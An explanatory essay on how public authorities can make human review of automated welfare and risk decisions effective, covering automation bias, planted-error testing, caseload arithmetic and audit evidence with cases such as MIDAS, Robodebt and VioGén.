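Human review can correct some of a system's errors and still miss many others. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when it acted without a human, compared with 44 per cent when someone had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably corrected many errors. They still let through far too many. Checking only the file also does not help people who missed the questionnaire because MIDAS sent it to a mailbox they seldom opened.

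People in the fourth role often lack the powers it requires. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards, and the helmsmen missed the notice showing which station was steering because it was too small. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Crootof and colleagues call a person who takes the blame in this way a "liability sponge".

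The municipality could divide the roles, with a lawyer checking the provisions and a caseworker talking to Parent A. It would then have to make sure that whoever signs knows what the other two found.

### A view before the output

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends many practical measures. For example, if the task is not urgent, officials may record their own view before they see the system's output. The caseworker might write that the illness seems serious because the daughter can't be left alone at night. If the system then proposes a refusal, the caseworker can compare it with her own view.

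Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after making a preliminary decision. But the physicians who checked a language model's citations had also answered first, and many still switched from a right answer to a wrong one that seemed to have a source. Deciding first evidently doesn't stop a persuasive output from changing an official's mind, though it does leave a record of the change.

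Recording an official's own judgment before they see the system's recommendation helps anyone checking the system's influence. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. They could have been deferring to the system or agreeing with it. If officers had recorded their own ratings first and 93 per cent had matched the system's, it would have had little influence, but if only 70 per cent had matched, it would have led officers to change many of their ratings.

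The drawback is that the official has to read the file before the machine can help her. She may also protect herself by writing "unclear" every time. A municipality could limit the measure to proposed refusals and a random sample of the other cases.

### Reasons for agreeing, too

Allegheny County required a written justification and a supervisor's approval only when staff overrode the tool, so agreeing with it took less work. The caseworker in the earlier example, who risked more blame for wrongly overriding the tool than for wrongly confirming its result, had to be more than 75 per cent sure the tool was wrong before she would override it. If she risked equal blame for either mistake, more than 50 per cent would be enough.

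Requiring reasons for every decision would bring the two closer together, and research mentioned earlier suggests that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly. But an official in a hurry will paste in boilerplate such as "I have considered all the evidence", and a language model can write her something more convincing. The municipality should therefore ask for one thing that depends on each file: the fact that counts most strongly against the outcome, and why it was not enough. For Parent A, the official would have to write a sentence about the nights.

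### Unusual cases and uncertain outputs

EDPS wants a welfare system to alert an official and hand over the case when something does not fit its criteria, such as income records that contradict what the applicant declared. This works for contradictions that a program can detect, but not when an unusual case looks ordinary, as with the first child whose new illness resembles glandular fever. EDPS warns that systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their abilities. The municipality should therefore send officials a random sample of the cases in which the model showed high confidence, as well as taking disputed cases out of routine processing.

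Caseworkers who are given only the difficult cases can lose skills over time. Green points to research from the 1980s onwards showing that automation can make people's remaining work harder while their skills decline. After two years of deciding only disputed illnesses, a caseworker may have lost her sense of how a normal recovery goes. Deciding some ordinary cases without the system would help her keep it.

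EDPS recommends showing users how confident a system is, but the evidence for this is weaker than the recommendation suggests. EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists judged 50 mammograms with a system's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. As EDPS describes it, the experiment shows the problem but did not test whether displaying confidence helps. A wrong suggestion marked "95 per cent confident" might do more damage than one without a number. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

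Parent A's caseworker also could not tell from a confidence figure whether the illness is serious. A note that the model had no information about the nights would be more useful, because she would then know what to look into.

### Training, time and blame

The EDPS recommends showing officials examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Green accepts that training helps but cites evidence that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Training may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it. The examples should also include cases in which the system was right and the official wrong, since Crootof and colleagues warn that too much distrust leads people to disregard good advice.

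Training staff to review a system's decisions can't make up for managers who discourage them from doing so. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but they had targets for how many went out, and many processed them without a proper review. In Poland, officials had the formal power to override jobseekers' profiles, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from using it.

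An employer can put pressure on staff without giving them instructions. EDPS reports an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Municipalities differ from banks, but a caseworker who hears every week that the budget is overspent knows her employer would prefer mistakes that save money.

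An authority should not blame officials for honest overrides that turn out to be wrong, but it need not protect them from all blame. Green would judge officials by whether the system was suitable and whether they could reasonably have been expected to oversee it.

### Sixty cases in a day

A municipality can estimate whether its officials have enough time before it buys anything. The figures here are invented. An official with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has

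420 minutes / 60 = 7 minutes for each.

Suppose Parent A's file contains eight pages: the application form, two pages from the hospital, a page about the nights, three pages of earlier correspondence and the proposed refusal. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading the file takes 16 minutes. The official would read less than half of it in seven minutes. If she also needs ten minutes to compare the evidence with the statute and five to record her reasons, the case takes 31 minutes.

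Many cases are simpler. Suppose that these take three minutes each and that *h* of the 60 are like Parent A's:

3(60 − h) + 31h ≤ 420

h ≤ 8.6

The official can therefore manage eight such files a day, without a break or a telephone call. If 20 arrive, the work takes 740 minutes, or about one and three-quarter working days. The municipality then has to hire someone, let applicants wait, or accept that the official won't read everything. If it doesn't choose, she will have to, and she will probably read less.

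### Fifty planted errors

People who have enough time to review decisions may still not pay attention, especially when errors are rare. Security staff who screen X-ray images face the same problem. Their employers use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could keep people who oversee automated decisions alert.

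A municipality could slip fictional applications with faulty drafts into the ordinary queue. One draft might cite a repealed provision, another ignore the latest hospital statement. Someone would have to intercept the letters before they went out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewers catch 35 of 50 errors, or 70 per cent. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a proportion, gives

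(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is 0.7, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 56 to 81 per cent.

If the system made 200 similar errors a year, the reviewers might miss as few as 38 or as many as 88. Estimating their catch rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 320 planted errors. The test is even less precise for individuals. If an official catches four out of five planted errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from 38 to 96 per cent, so the municipality shouldn't discipline or promote anyone on that basis.

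The municipality must also include sound drafts, because an official who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. In the earlier formula for the final error rate, the planted errors help estimate *d*, the share of errors that officials correct, and the sound drafts help estimate *f*, the share of correct outputs that they spoil.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. In baggage screening, a weapon is either in the bag or not, but lawyers may disagree about whether an illness is serious. Planted errors therefore work best for wrong facts, missing evidence and invented law. A municipality that planted only misspelt names would get an excellent result without learning whether its reviewers catch serious errors.

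### What an auditor should ask for

EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the officials as well as the software. Five kinds of evidence would be useful, though each has a blind spot:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates by official and type of case | Which officials or cases stand out, if cases are comparable | Whether the overrides were right |
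| Time per case | That an official had no chance to read the file | That she read it while it was open |
| Results of planted errors | How many errors of the planted kinds officials catch | How well they judge open questions |
| Appeals upheld | Mistakes that an appeal board found | Mistakes affecting people who never appealed |
| A sample of reasons compared with the file | Whether the letter deals with the facts of this case | Whether the official decided for those reasons |

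They are more informative together. Offices A and B in the earlier example had the same override rate, but if their officials caught planted errors as often as real ones, A would catch nearly all of 50 planted errors and B would catch two or three.

Appeal figures alone don't show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose that a municipality refuses 400 applications, 40 people appeal and 10 win. If the 360 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, they would include another 90 mistakes. If everyone with a good case appealed, they would include none. The auditor could estimate the real number by having lawyers re-examine a random sample of the 360. She should also ask why the 10 appeals succeeded. An appeal won on a hospital statement that lay unread in the file is strong evidence that the caseworker was careless, unlike one won on a statement that arrived after the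 refusal.

An auditor comparing the reasons with the file should read the file first and look for what the machine's draft left out. If the draft ignored the nights and the final letter discusses them, somebody probably read Parent A's account. If 50 final letters repeat their drafts word for word, the drafts may have been excellent, or the official may not have checked them. The auditor would need the official's earlier views or the planted errors to tell which. A blind comparison of drafts would not help, because it does not show how the official treats a single draft in her daily work.

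Sampling can check the human review but can't replace it. EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. The British regulator's draft criteria likewise require a human in every case. EDPS advises auditors to check risky or uncertain cases more often, which is sensible as long as they don't report the error rate in that sample as the rate for the whole office.

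None of this establishes what result is good enough, and EDPS says that common standards for measuring oversight are still urgently needed. American railway rules offer a partial answer. According to Crootof and colleagues, they require companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that these can later be compared with experience. A municipality could set a written target before it starts, such as officials catching at least 85 per cent of planted errors, because managers will otherwise be tempted to call any result satisfactory. A result of 35 out of 50 would then count as a failure, because the whole interval lies below the target. If the target were 80 per cent, the municipality would have to test further.

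### Does thorough review cancel the savings?

Time logs and planted errors can also damage the work they measure. Officials who know they are being timed may leave files open while they do something else, and those who expect punishment for a missed error may reject sound drafts. The municipality can reduce these effects by using the results mainly to adjust caseloads and training, but can't remove them.

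The larger objection is that careful review uses up time the municipality bought the system to save. Suppose that deciding Parent A's case from scratch takes 90 minutes. A seven-minute check of the machine's proposal saves 83 minutes and a 31-minute review saves 59, so proper review takes up less than a third of the promised saving. If a second official reviews the case independently, as the EDPS suggests for critical decisions, the saving falls to 28 minutes, before counting the time spent on audits and tests.

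These figures hold only if checking a case is much quicker than deciding it. Green argues that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. For a question like whether an illness is serious, he may well be right, because the caseworker has to weigh the same evidence either way. If her review takes the full 90 minutes, the proposed outcome saves no time and may bias her. The municipality would do better to let her decide and use the machine for tasks she can check quickly, such as finding missing documents or calculating the payment.

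Slow decisions also harm people, because other households wait for their money while an official spends half an hour confirming a clear case. That is a reason for officials to spend most of their time on proposed refusals and disputed facts, but it does not justify spending seven minutes on Parent A's case. If the savings depend on nobody reading the file, the municipality wants an automated decision and should ask the legislature for permission to make one instead of paying an official to sign it.
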